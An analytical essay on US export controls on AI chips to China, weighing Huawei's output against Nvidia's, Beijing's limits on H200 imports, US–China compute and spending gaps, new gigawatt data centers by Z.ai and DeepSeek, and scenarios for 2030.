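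Huawei makes more chips than its American critics expected, but it is still far behind. It is less clear whether the gap is growing. Huawei's new 950 is rated below the 910C, as McGuire predicted, but the company has also moved its next training chip to an earlier date, and Epoch expects the gap to stay at about four years.

A widening gap between Huawei and Nvidia wouldn't refute Liao, because Huawei could still be growing faster than it would have without the controls. McGuire's comparison is better evidence on whether the United States is keeping its lead than on whether the controls helped Huawei.

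His other main argument concerns how much compute China would gain from US chip sales. He estimated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. He seems to be comparing yearly totals, and the estimate holds up on that basis. Three million H200s would provide about 3 million H100e. The 4 million Ascend 950s in his high case for 2027 would provide about 2 million, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's entire 2026 output to provide 0.88 million.

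### Did Beijing need a push?

Chinese policy before the controls supports Feith's account of what Beijing wanted. The government set up its first national chip investment fund in 2014 and made domestic chips a goal of its Made in China 2025 plan a year later. SMIC's order for an EUV machine and Huawei's plans for a 7-nanometre AI chip also predate the 2022 controls.

But after years of state investment, Chinese customers still bought almost all their AI chips from Nvidia, if Huang's 95 percent is right. Nvidia's share then fell to 55 percent in 2025 and 34 percent in the first half of 2026, while Huawei's rose from 20.3 to 28 percent, according to figures in 快科技. The timing suggests that the controls got many buyers to switch to Chinese chips, which industrial policy alone had not done.

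快科技 doesn't say where its market shares come from or whether they are based on units or revenue. The figures probably leave out smuggled and rented chips, so Nvidia's real share of the compute that Chinese companies use is likely to be higher. The article also repeats a forecast that Chinese chips will take nearly 90 percent of the market in 2026. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's 34 percent in the first half of the year, unless second-half sales are more than double first-half sales and almost none of them go to foreign companies.

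Other suppliers benefited too. The combined market share of those other than Nvidia and Huawei rose from about 25 percent to 38 percent, a larger gain than Huawei's. Some of this gain may have gone to AMD, but most of it presumably went to Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Hygon.

Beijing has also strengthened its chip policy since 2022. Jordamøn reports that the government launched a third national chip fund, worth $47.5 billion, in May 2024, and that Shanghai and other cities began requiring state-owned data centers to buy more than half of their chips from Chinese suppliers. The largest measure is the plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan over five years on data centers whose core technology must be at least 80 percent Chinese. Gao describes the plan as a government-led effort to spread AI through areas such as health care and city management.

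At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, 2 trillion yuan (about $294 billion) would pay for roughly 8 gigawatts, or 1.5 a year. Huawei's 2026 output would fill about 2.3 gigawatts, so the plan alone could use most of it. If the 80 percent rule applied to spending, foreign suppliers could compete for at most $12 billion a year, far less than Huang's $50 billion. Private companies could still spend their own money on Nvidia's chips if Beijing allowed it.

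Nobody can say how much of this Beijing would have done without the controls. It had two chip funds before the US restricted advanced chips for the whole country, so a third was likely anyway. But the controls probably made Beijing more willing to require data centers to use Chinese technology. That rule forces Chinese companies to accept worse hardware, which is much easier to defend when Washington might cut off the better hardware.

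### What happened when Washington allowed sales?

After years of tightening export controls, the United States cleared Nvidia's H20 and H200 chips for sale to China. Sales did not recover quickly, which suggests that US restrictions were not the only thing keeping Chinese companies from buying Nvidia.

Beijing urged its technology companies not to use the H20. In January 2026 it told customs officers to block the H200, and by April Nvidia had sold none in China. Sales began later, but EconoTimes reports that they made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to 26 July. Nvidia told investors that it could not sell all the H200s it had licences for because of Chinese restrictions, and it took a charge of $0.4 billion.

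Sales then grew to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, which together would have as much compute as Huawei's whole Horinger site. AsiaOne reports that Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 chips each, which is consistent with that estimate. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Nvidia gave no reason when it announced the end of shipments on 17 November.

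The chips in Hong Kong total about 600,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is more than a gigawatt of Huawei's 910Cs would provide and about two thirds of what Huawei will make in 2026. Beijing kept them out of the mainland while Chinese labs were turning away customers and Huawei had sold out of its main chip.

McGuire had called Beijing's refusal of the H20 "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to get better chips. That was a reasonable guess in 2025, but Beijing then got permission to buy the H200, a much better chip, and still kept most of them out. Feith suggests that some officials may want to force Chinese labs to use Huawei's chips, while others may be waiting for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips or know that labs can already get them by smuggling and renting. The small number of H200s that Beijing let in looks most like rationing, which gave the leading companies some relief without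 taking many customers from Huawei.

McGuire worried about three million H200s going to China, but China seems to have accepted around 3 percent of that number. Washington had approved the sale, but Beijing's restrictions limited it and so protected the US lead in compute.

Huang can reply that the reprieve came too late because the controls had already persuaded Beijing to do without Nvidia, and he may be right. But if Beijing's decision no longer depends on what Washington allows, selling chips won't win the market back. The argument that the controls backfired is therefore stronger as a criticism of imposing them in 2022 than as a reason to loosen them in 2026.

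### Has the United States lost sales and influence?

Nvidia has lost sales in China but has had no trouble finding other buyers. Its quarterly revenue rose 85 percent in a year to $81.6 billion, according to OODA Loop's *Nvidia says it has ‘largely conceded’ China’s AI chip market to Huawei*. As long as Nvidia can sell everything it makes, chips that don't go to China go to someone else, and the lost revenue is much smaller than $50 billion. The loss would grow if demand elsewhere slowed.

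There is also little evidence so far of lost influence abroad. Huang said in May that Huawei was exporting its technology around the world, but weeks later Huawei shelved its plans to sell Ascend chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. That shortage also weakens his comparison with 5G, because Huawei had plenty of 5G equipment to sell abroad.

Selling Nvidia's chips to China might have helped Huawei's exports. If Alibaba and ByteDance could fill their data centers with H200s, Huawei would have more Ascends left over for Malaysia or Egypt. McGuire found no large cluster of AI chips outside China that a Chinese company owned and ran, and thought H200 sales would let Chinese cloud companies start building them.

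Huang's claim that China has "all the chips they need" is the least convincing part of his case. Huawei's own executives say supply falls far short of demand. On 3 December Huang himself told senators he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Feith cites an estimate that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's total compute by the end of 2025. Buyers wouldn't risk buying smuggled chips if Chinese chips met their needs.

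### Demand is not the same as ability

In early 2025 Rhodium Group wrote that officials in Washington had stopped arguing about whether export controls would speed up Chinese self-reliance. They assumed the controls would, and accepted that drawback. In Rhodium's account, they were betting that China would struggle to make the chips without foreign help, however much its companies wanted them.

Each type of control gives some Chinese company new customers, but most of them also make it harder for China to produce AI chips.

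| What the US restricts | Who gains customers in China | Effect on China's ability to make AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Finished Nvidia chips | Huawei, Cambricon and other designers | Raises it gradually, through revenue and experience |
| Production at TSMC | SMIC | Lowers it for now, because SMIC's processes are worse, but gives SMIC practice |
| High-bandwidth memory | CXMT | Lowers it sharply until CXMT can supply enough |
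| Chipmaking machines | Chinese toolmakers | Lowers it for years, though it may raise it in the long run |

The term "China's chip industry" is too broad for this dispute, as the second row shows. The rule that cut Huawei off from TSMC probably made Huawei a weaker chip designer than it would otherwise be today, and SMIC a stronger manufacturer.

Jordamøn reports that Huawei expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Nvidia takes in $12 billion in about two weeks. The prices of Huawei's 910C and 950DT both rose, which suggests that demand grew faster than production, although part of the increase comes from the worldwide shortage of memory. The sell-outs and shelved exports also suggest that customers want far more chips than Huawei can make.

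Much of Huawei's growth up to 2025 also depended on dies from TSMC and memory from Korea rather than on Chinese factories. Huawei got those parts because the controls came late or were evaded, so the chips built with them don't show that the controls sped up Chinese manufacturing.

Demand for domestic chips can still improve China's chipmaking over time. SMIC raised the share of working chips on its Ascend production line from 20 to 40 percent in about a year, according to a Financial Times report that Rhodium Group cites. Factories get better at a process mostly by running it, and SMIC had these orders because Huawei couldn't legally go to TSMC. Jordamøn adds that SMIC plans to double its 7-nanometre capacity in 2026 and is testing a 5-nanometre process. Huawei's very large linked systems and its new chip that works without HBM are also responses to shortages that the controls created.

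Dutch and Japanese toolmakers say that making them stop servicing machines in Chinese factories would backfire, and their governments have refused to do it. The companies argue that Chinese engineers they trained would take over the work, leaving China even less dependent on foreign suppliers. This is plausible for maintenance and simpler machines, but much less so for EUV lithography, where Epoch AI expects no Chinese machine before 2030.

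So far, the controls on chipmaking machines and memory have probably held back Chinese chip production more than the ban on Nvidia's chips has helped it. Two years after the memory controls, no Chinese company was making HBM in volume, even though Huawei would buy all it could get. Extra revenue doesn't help Huawei much because it can't legally buy the parts it is short of.

This suggests a policy that neither side quite defends: sell China finished chips, but keep the machines and memory from it. In theory, that would take customers from Huawei without making it easier for Huawei to produce chips. Huang mainly argues about finished chips, while Feith thinks the machines may matter most of all, so their positions conflict less than they appear to. Feith would still object, as would Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who said in July that the United States should sell China neither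 powerful chips nor chipmaking equipment. (His company competes with Chinese labs.)

Their objection is strongest while Huawei is sold out. The H200s that reached China in 2026 added to the country's compute and probably replaced few Ascends, because Huawei could sell all the Ascends it could make. Nvidia's sales would start to hold Huawei back only once Huawei had chips it couldn't sell, and by then it might be much harder to displace.

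### What the Z.ai site adds

The data center is evidence about demand for Chinese chips. Z.ai is a clearer case than Alibaba or ByteDance, which could legally buy some H200s and had to weigh Beijing's wishes against their own. The Entity List largely prevented Z.ai from buying them.

It is uncertain how much business this gave Chinese chipmakers. Filling a gigawatt with 910Cs would cost about $11 billion at September prices, nearly as much as all the AI chip revenue Huawei expects in 2026, which is another sign that the site was far from full. The 100,000 Chinese chips that Z.ai confirmed in August are a better basis for an estimate. If they were all 910Cs at the same price, they would have cost about $1.6 billion, or about 13 percent of Huawei's expected AI chip revenue. That is still a very large order for a company of Z.ai's size, even if someone else bought the chips and rented them out.

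The site can't show that China has become better at making chips unless someone finds out which chips it uses. If they are Huawei's 910Cs, they may only reflect what the company managed to buy abroad. Large numbers of 950DTs with Chinese memory would be good evidence that Chinese manufacturing had improved, but Huawei has not yet supplied those in volume.

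## What does the facility change in the US–China compute race?

Z.ai's data center changes the national balance very little. A full gigawatt of Huawei chips would reduce the US lead from about six times China's compute to a little over five times, and only if those chips added to what China would have installed anyway. The site could matter much more to Z.ai, because one well-supplied lab can train a strong model even in a country that is short of chips.

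### Why is the power gap smaller than the compute gap?

The United States has a little over twice as much data center capacity as China but six to nine times as much AI compute. Everlyn and colleagues put US capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026 and China's at over 24. Rhodium Group expects a sixfold US lead in compute in 2027 if Washington doesn't enforce its export controls more strictly. Dan Wang of the Hoover Institution, writing in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the current lead at roughly sevenfold. Parrack (2026) uses a ninefold lead in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research group Forethought.

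Most of the difference comes from the chips. A gigawatt of current Nvidia systems provides 2.1 to 2.5 times as much compute as a gigawatt of Huawei's 910Cs, and multiplying that by 2.3 gives a compute gap of about five to six times. This estimate is rough because both countries run a mix of old and new chips, and the capacity figures include vacant halls and ordinary data centers that store files or run websites.

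ChinaTalk tried in April 2026 to count the compute available to Chinese companies and arrived at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

- about 1,030,000 that they rent abroad,
- 904,000 from Chinese chip designers,
- 460,000 from foreign chips they bought legally, and
- 450,000 from smuggled chips.

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese models need, gave almost the same total. A reader also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. If that figure counts 16-bit operations, it equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to the 1.8 million that ChinaTalk places inside China. Smuggling is the least certain part of the total. The 1.5 gigawatts of restricted chips that Nanos and colleagues report would bring China's total to around 4 million H100 equivalents.

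ChinaTalk compares its total for China with about 20 million H100e worldwide. Assuming the United States could use all the rest, it had about six times as much compute as China. A full gigawatt of 910Cs would add roughly half a million H100e to China's side and cut the ratio to a little over five. A tenth of a gigawatt would barely change the ratio.

Meanwhile, American capacity is growing quickly. At its 2026 rate, Nvidia makes half a million H100e in about eight days.

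### Spending

Chinese companies are investing much more than they did a year ago, but still far less than American ones. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together invested $20 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than twice as much as a year earlier. For the first time on record, all three spent more cash than they brought in. Everlyn and colleagues note that the $20 billion total leaves out ByteDance, the largest spender, which occupies about a fifth of China's data center capacity and rents nearly all of it.

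The big American cloud companies spent $443 billion in 2025, according to the personal blog Taggart Tech. That is about $111 billion a quarter, more than five times what the three Chinese companies spent in their record quarter. The gap in compute is even wider, because Nvidia's chips do several times as much arithmetic per dollar as Huawei's.

Stanford's AI Index 2026, quoted on the website *US vs China*, shows a much larger gap in private AI investment, with $285.9 billion in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China. But that comparison leaves out government money, which matters more in China. State funds there have put about $184 billion into AI since 2000, and Beijing also announced a $138 billion venture fund in 2025.

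China's grid companies also plan to invest over 5 trillion yuan ($746 billion) between 2026 and 2030. Data centers will benefit from this investment, although it doesn't count as AI spending.

### When would China's electricity start to count?

China has far more electricity than its AI chips can use. It generated 10.6 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2025, 2.4 times as much as the United States (Yew and Wen, 2026, *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*). Since 2020 it has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity, compared with about 200 in the United States, and it plans another 1,500 by 2030.

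Chinese builders are also fast, routinely finishing a 100-megawatt data center in under a year, often from prefabricated modules. In advanced economies, a new transmission line alone can take four to eight years, and waiting times for important grid parts have doubled in three years. OpenAI has warned Washington that an "electron gap" with China threatens America's lead in AI.

For now, this advantage gives China little extra compute. Huawei's entire 2026 chip output would need about 2.3 gigawatts, while China plans to add an average of 300 gigawatts of generating capacity a year. Two thirds of that growth should come from renewables, which often run well below capacity. Even if each year's new plants averaged only a fifth of capacity, they would supply 60 gigawatts, about 26 times what Huawei's 2026 chips would need.

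In the United States, power is closer to being the limit. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips for 2026 would need about 12 gigawatts if each used as much power as those in Colossus 2, although some will go to other countries. If American companies can't connect their chips to the grid, the US lead in working compute will shrink even if Chinese chipmaking doesn't improve.

Once China had chips in large numbers, its spare electricity would let it make up for chips less efficient than Nvidia's by running more of them. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s a year. At the 910C's efficiency, those would need roughly 20 to 40 gigawatts of new data centers annually. China could probably power that much, as few other countries could.

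Wang used to think China was better placed in the long run because compute was its one big constraint, and if it solved that, it would have almost every other advantage. He has become more doubtful over the past year because the compute gap keeps widening. He now expects Chinese chips to take at least another decade to come close to the best American ones.

### DeepSeek's gigawatt in Ulanqab

DeepSeek is planning a gigawatt of data center capacity in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, about 350 kilometres from Beijing. It intends to build part of the capacity and rent the rest, with at least some running by the end of 2027 or early 2028, according to iFeng's *DeepSeek拟在内蒙古建设大型AI数据中心 增加1吉瓦算力* (2026), a summary of a Bloomberg report of 31 July. That target is about a year and a half after Z.ai reportedly switched on part of its site.

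The same summary describes Z.ai as still building its gigawatt project and planning to use only Chinese chips, although eleven days earlier Bloomberg's source had called the site finished. It also says a gigawatt AI data center would be far larger than any a Chinese company was then running. The wording may be loose, but it is further evidence that little of Z.ai's capacity was in use.

Ulanqab is cold and has cheap power. Huxiu's *当乌兰察布遇见DeepSeek* (2026) reports prices there as low as 0.35 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with more than 0.6 in eastern China. A one-gigawatt site at full load would save about 2.2 billion yuan ($320 million) a year, less than 1 percent of the cost of building and equipping it.

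Huxiu emphasizes the local grid in explaining the choice of Ulanqab. Western Inner Mongolia has its own grid company under the regional government, which makes it easier to connect data centers directly to wind and solar farms. Huxiu argues that climate and prices can't explain the choice, because Ulanqab had the same advantages in 2013 and for a decade attracted mostly storage and backup centers.

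DeepSeek would struggle to pay for a full gigawatt. It raised more than $7 billion in June, according to The Energy Mag's *DeepSeek Plans 1-Gigawatt AI Data Center in Inner Mongolia*. At Epoch AI's figure of $38 billion per gigawatt, $7 billion would equip about 185 megawatts. The 160,000 Huawei chips that DeepSeek reportedly wants to install would need about 285 megawatts.

By September, the builders of Envision's Galaxy campus, also in Ulanqab, had delivered only its first 120 megawatts. Global Times' *Envision, DeepSeek’s Ulanqab pivot taps China’s energy strengths, natl plan* (2026) had reported in August that the campus, with a planned capacity of 2 gigawatts, was complete and operating.

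Chinese companies seem to secure land and power early and install chips as they become available. Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 gigawatts of Chinese projects with delivery dates and another 30 gigawatts that companies have only announced. How much compute these sites will hold depends on chip production and on what the US government lets Chinese companies buy or rent.

### Two scenarios for 2030

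Rhodium Group modelled two directions for US policy in December 2026, comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms, including rented compute.

In the transactional scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies can rent American AI chips through large US cloud providers. In the strict scenario, the administration and Congress enforce the controls on remote access and smuggling and withdraw the licences for H200 sales. In both scenarios, Rhodium considers it necessary to stop smuggling and unregulated renting.

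| US policy | US lead in 2027 | 2030, weak growth in Chinese chip output | 2030, strong growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times (6 without it) | 17 times | 5 times |

The doubling in 2027 is plausible. By ChinaTalk's count, rented and smuggled chips make up 52 percent of China's compute, so losing them would roughly double the US lead.

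By 2030, Chinese chip production matters as much as US export policy. With neither strong domestic production nor access to American chips, China has about 6 percent as much compute as the United States, a 17-fold US lead. With one of the two, China has about 20 percent, a fivefold lead, and with both it has about 33 percent, a threefold lead. If the US total is about the same in each case, strong production and access to American chips each add about 13 or 14 percentage points.

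Those extra chips make a bigger relative difference under strict enforcement because China has little other compute. They multiply its total by 3.4, compared with 1.7 under the transactional policy. Chips already in China would keep working, but they would matter less as American companies installed newer ones.

The strong-growth case looks optimistic, since even in Epoch AI's best case for 2030, Huawei makes less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028. Other Chinese designers would add to China's total, and some of Nvidia's chips leave the United States. But to narrow the US lead to fivefold without American chips, China would need several very good years, starting soon.

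Estimates of what chip sales would do also depend on assumptions about how much Chinese factories can produce. The Institute for Progress (2026) calculated in March that the H200 rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would give Chinese labs about four times as much compute as China could make itself that year. If Epoch's higher estimate of Huawei's output is right, the same million chips would provide only about 15 percent more compute than domestic production.

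An earlier Institute for Progress estimate covered only the compute added in 2026. With no exports and no smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If Washington approved exports of Nvidia's B30A, a chip from the newer Blackwell generation, the ratio would fall below four.

Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between its two scenarios. Fear of Chinese retaliation and technology executives' changing influence in the White House could keep Washington from committing to either policy, while Beijing continues to pursue self-reliance.

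### How can Chinese models be so good with so little compute?

Chinese labs have produced models close to the American frontier despite China's compute shortage. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) compares China with the G7 and its partners on each part of the AI industry. It rates the G7 side as dominant in chips and cloud computing, but the two sides as equal in AI models.

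RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make an excellent product, but it can't make as many units or try out as many new designs as a company with several lines. Even American companies use only a fraction of their compute to train their leading models, so a Chinese lab can compete if it gives one important training run enough chips.

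CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the race should be measured by whether China can concentrate enough compute in at least one lab to match the Americans, not by national totals. The paper estimated that China could already build clusters of 100,000 chips and perhaps keep up as American clusters grew to 300,000 or 500,000. It predicted that this strategy would fail in the long run, because training one frontier model could take millions of chips by 2030.

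A full gigawatt would give Z.ai six or seven times as much compute as the 100,000 domestic chips it has confirmed, if those chips perform like 910Cs. Parrack estimates that a leading US lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart. A Chinese lab that raised its compute to 3.5 times the current level, through a new site or by pooling chips with rivals, would have about as much as the US lab has today.

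Concentrating chips at one lab would leave other Chinese labs with fewer, though. Beijing could order companies to pool their chips, but for now the labs are competing for them.

Chinese labs also stretch their compute with more efficient designs. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Chan described several:

- Models that use only some of their parameters for each token. Meituan's LongCat-2.0 uses about 3 percent.
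- DeepSeek's sparse attention, which Z.ai has adopted. An ordinary model compares each token with every earlier one, while this method selects the most relevant and skips the rest.
- Moonshot's hybrid linear attention, which handles texts of up to a million tokens with much less computation and memory.

These methods let a lab reach a given level of quality with fewer chips. They don't necessarily narrow the gap between the US and China, because American labs can use the same methods on larger clusters.

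The gap between model quality and the capacity to serve users was most visible in July 2026. *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released on 16 July, came close to Anthropic's Fable 5 and took first place in one independent ranking. The same month, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers, apparently because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted to pay for the model.

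Publishing models for anyone to download partly solves this problem because, as Bresnick points out, foreign data centers with American chips can then run them. But it doesn't give the developers more chips for experiments.

A shortage of computing capacity to run AI models complicates China's broader strategy. According to JPMorganChase, the United States expects the most capable models to bring a lasting strategic advantage, while China expects more from wide adoption and from building AI into physical systems. Wide adoption also takes a lot of compute. RAND describes AI systems as virtual employees, whose number depends on how many chips a country has to run them.

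Parity between Chinese and American models may also be temporary. In November, Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Later that month, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and blamed both export controls and the crackdown on distillation. If distillation did much to keep Chinese models close, their quality in July made China's compute look more adequate than it was.

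### Would a lead in 2027 be decisive?

How much these ratios matter depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Labs have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. Rhodium writes that full self-improvement, in which models build their successors without human help, is not yet possible but may be getting close.

Anthropic and many supporters of strict controls think the United States should use its compute advantage while it lasts and deny China more chips, because the first country to reach full AI self-improvement could gain a decisive lead. They also argue that full self-improvement may be dangerous enough to require limits on the speed of development. The United States could accept such limits only if China slowed down too, which is another reason they want tight controls.

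Jensen Huang and others see self-improvement as another normal step in AI development. On this view, a temporary lead is worth less than keeping Chinese companies dependent on American compute, and tighter controls would only speed up China's self-reliance.

Parrack roughly estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute as a rival might do research only about 1.9 times as fast, because it can run more experiments and more AI researchers at once, but some work has to happen in sequence. An American lab with that advantage would gain almost 11 months on its Chinese rival in a year. Parrack's figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute. If so, doubling the compute gap would increase the American speed advantage by about 40 percent.

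An 11-month gain could be decisive if AI kept accelerating and the leader could keep its methods secret. Parrack doubts that the US could do so at present, because China could close much of the gap overnight by distilling American models or stealing their weights and research secrets. Chinese labs have also stayed within months of the frontier with far less compute, which is evidence against compute alone creating an unbeatable lead. But they did so while AI was still doing only part of the research and distillation was easier.

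Parrack, who supports slowing frontier research on safety grounds, thinks the United States has room to do so because it leads China by several years in compute but only a few months in research. Suppose the United States has nine units of compute and China has one, and China spends half of its unit on research. An American lab could match that with half a unit, leaving the United States 8.5 units for other uses, 17 times China's remaining 0.5. This works only if export controls continue to hold and American labs can protect their secrets.

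If the decisive period is 2027, the gigawatt projects will probably come too late. DeepSeek's site would barely have opened, and Z.ai's would provide only as much compute as the chips already installed there. If the effects of self-improvement build up over many years, China's chip production in 2030, electricity supply, and construction speed matter more. A finished data center with few chips would then be useful, because Z.ai could fill it as soon as Chinese factories made enough.
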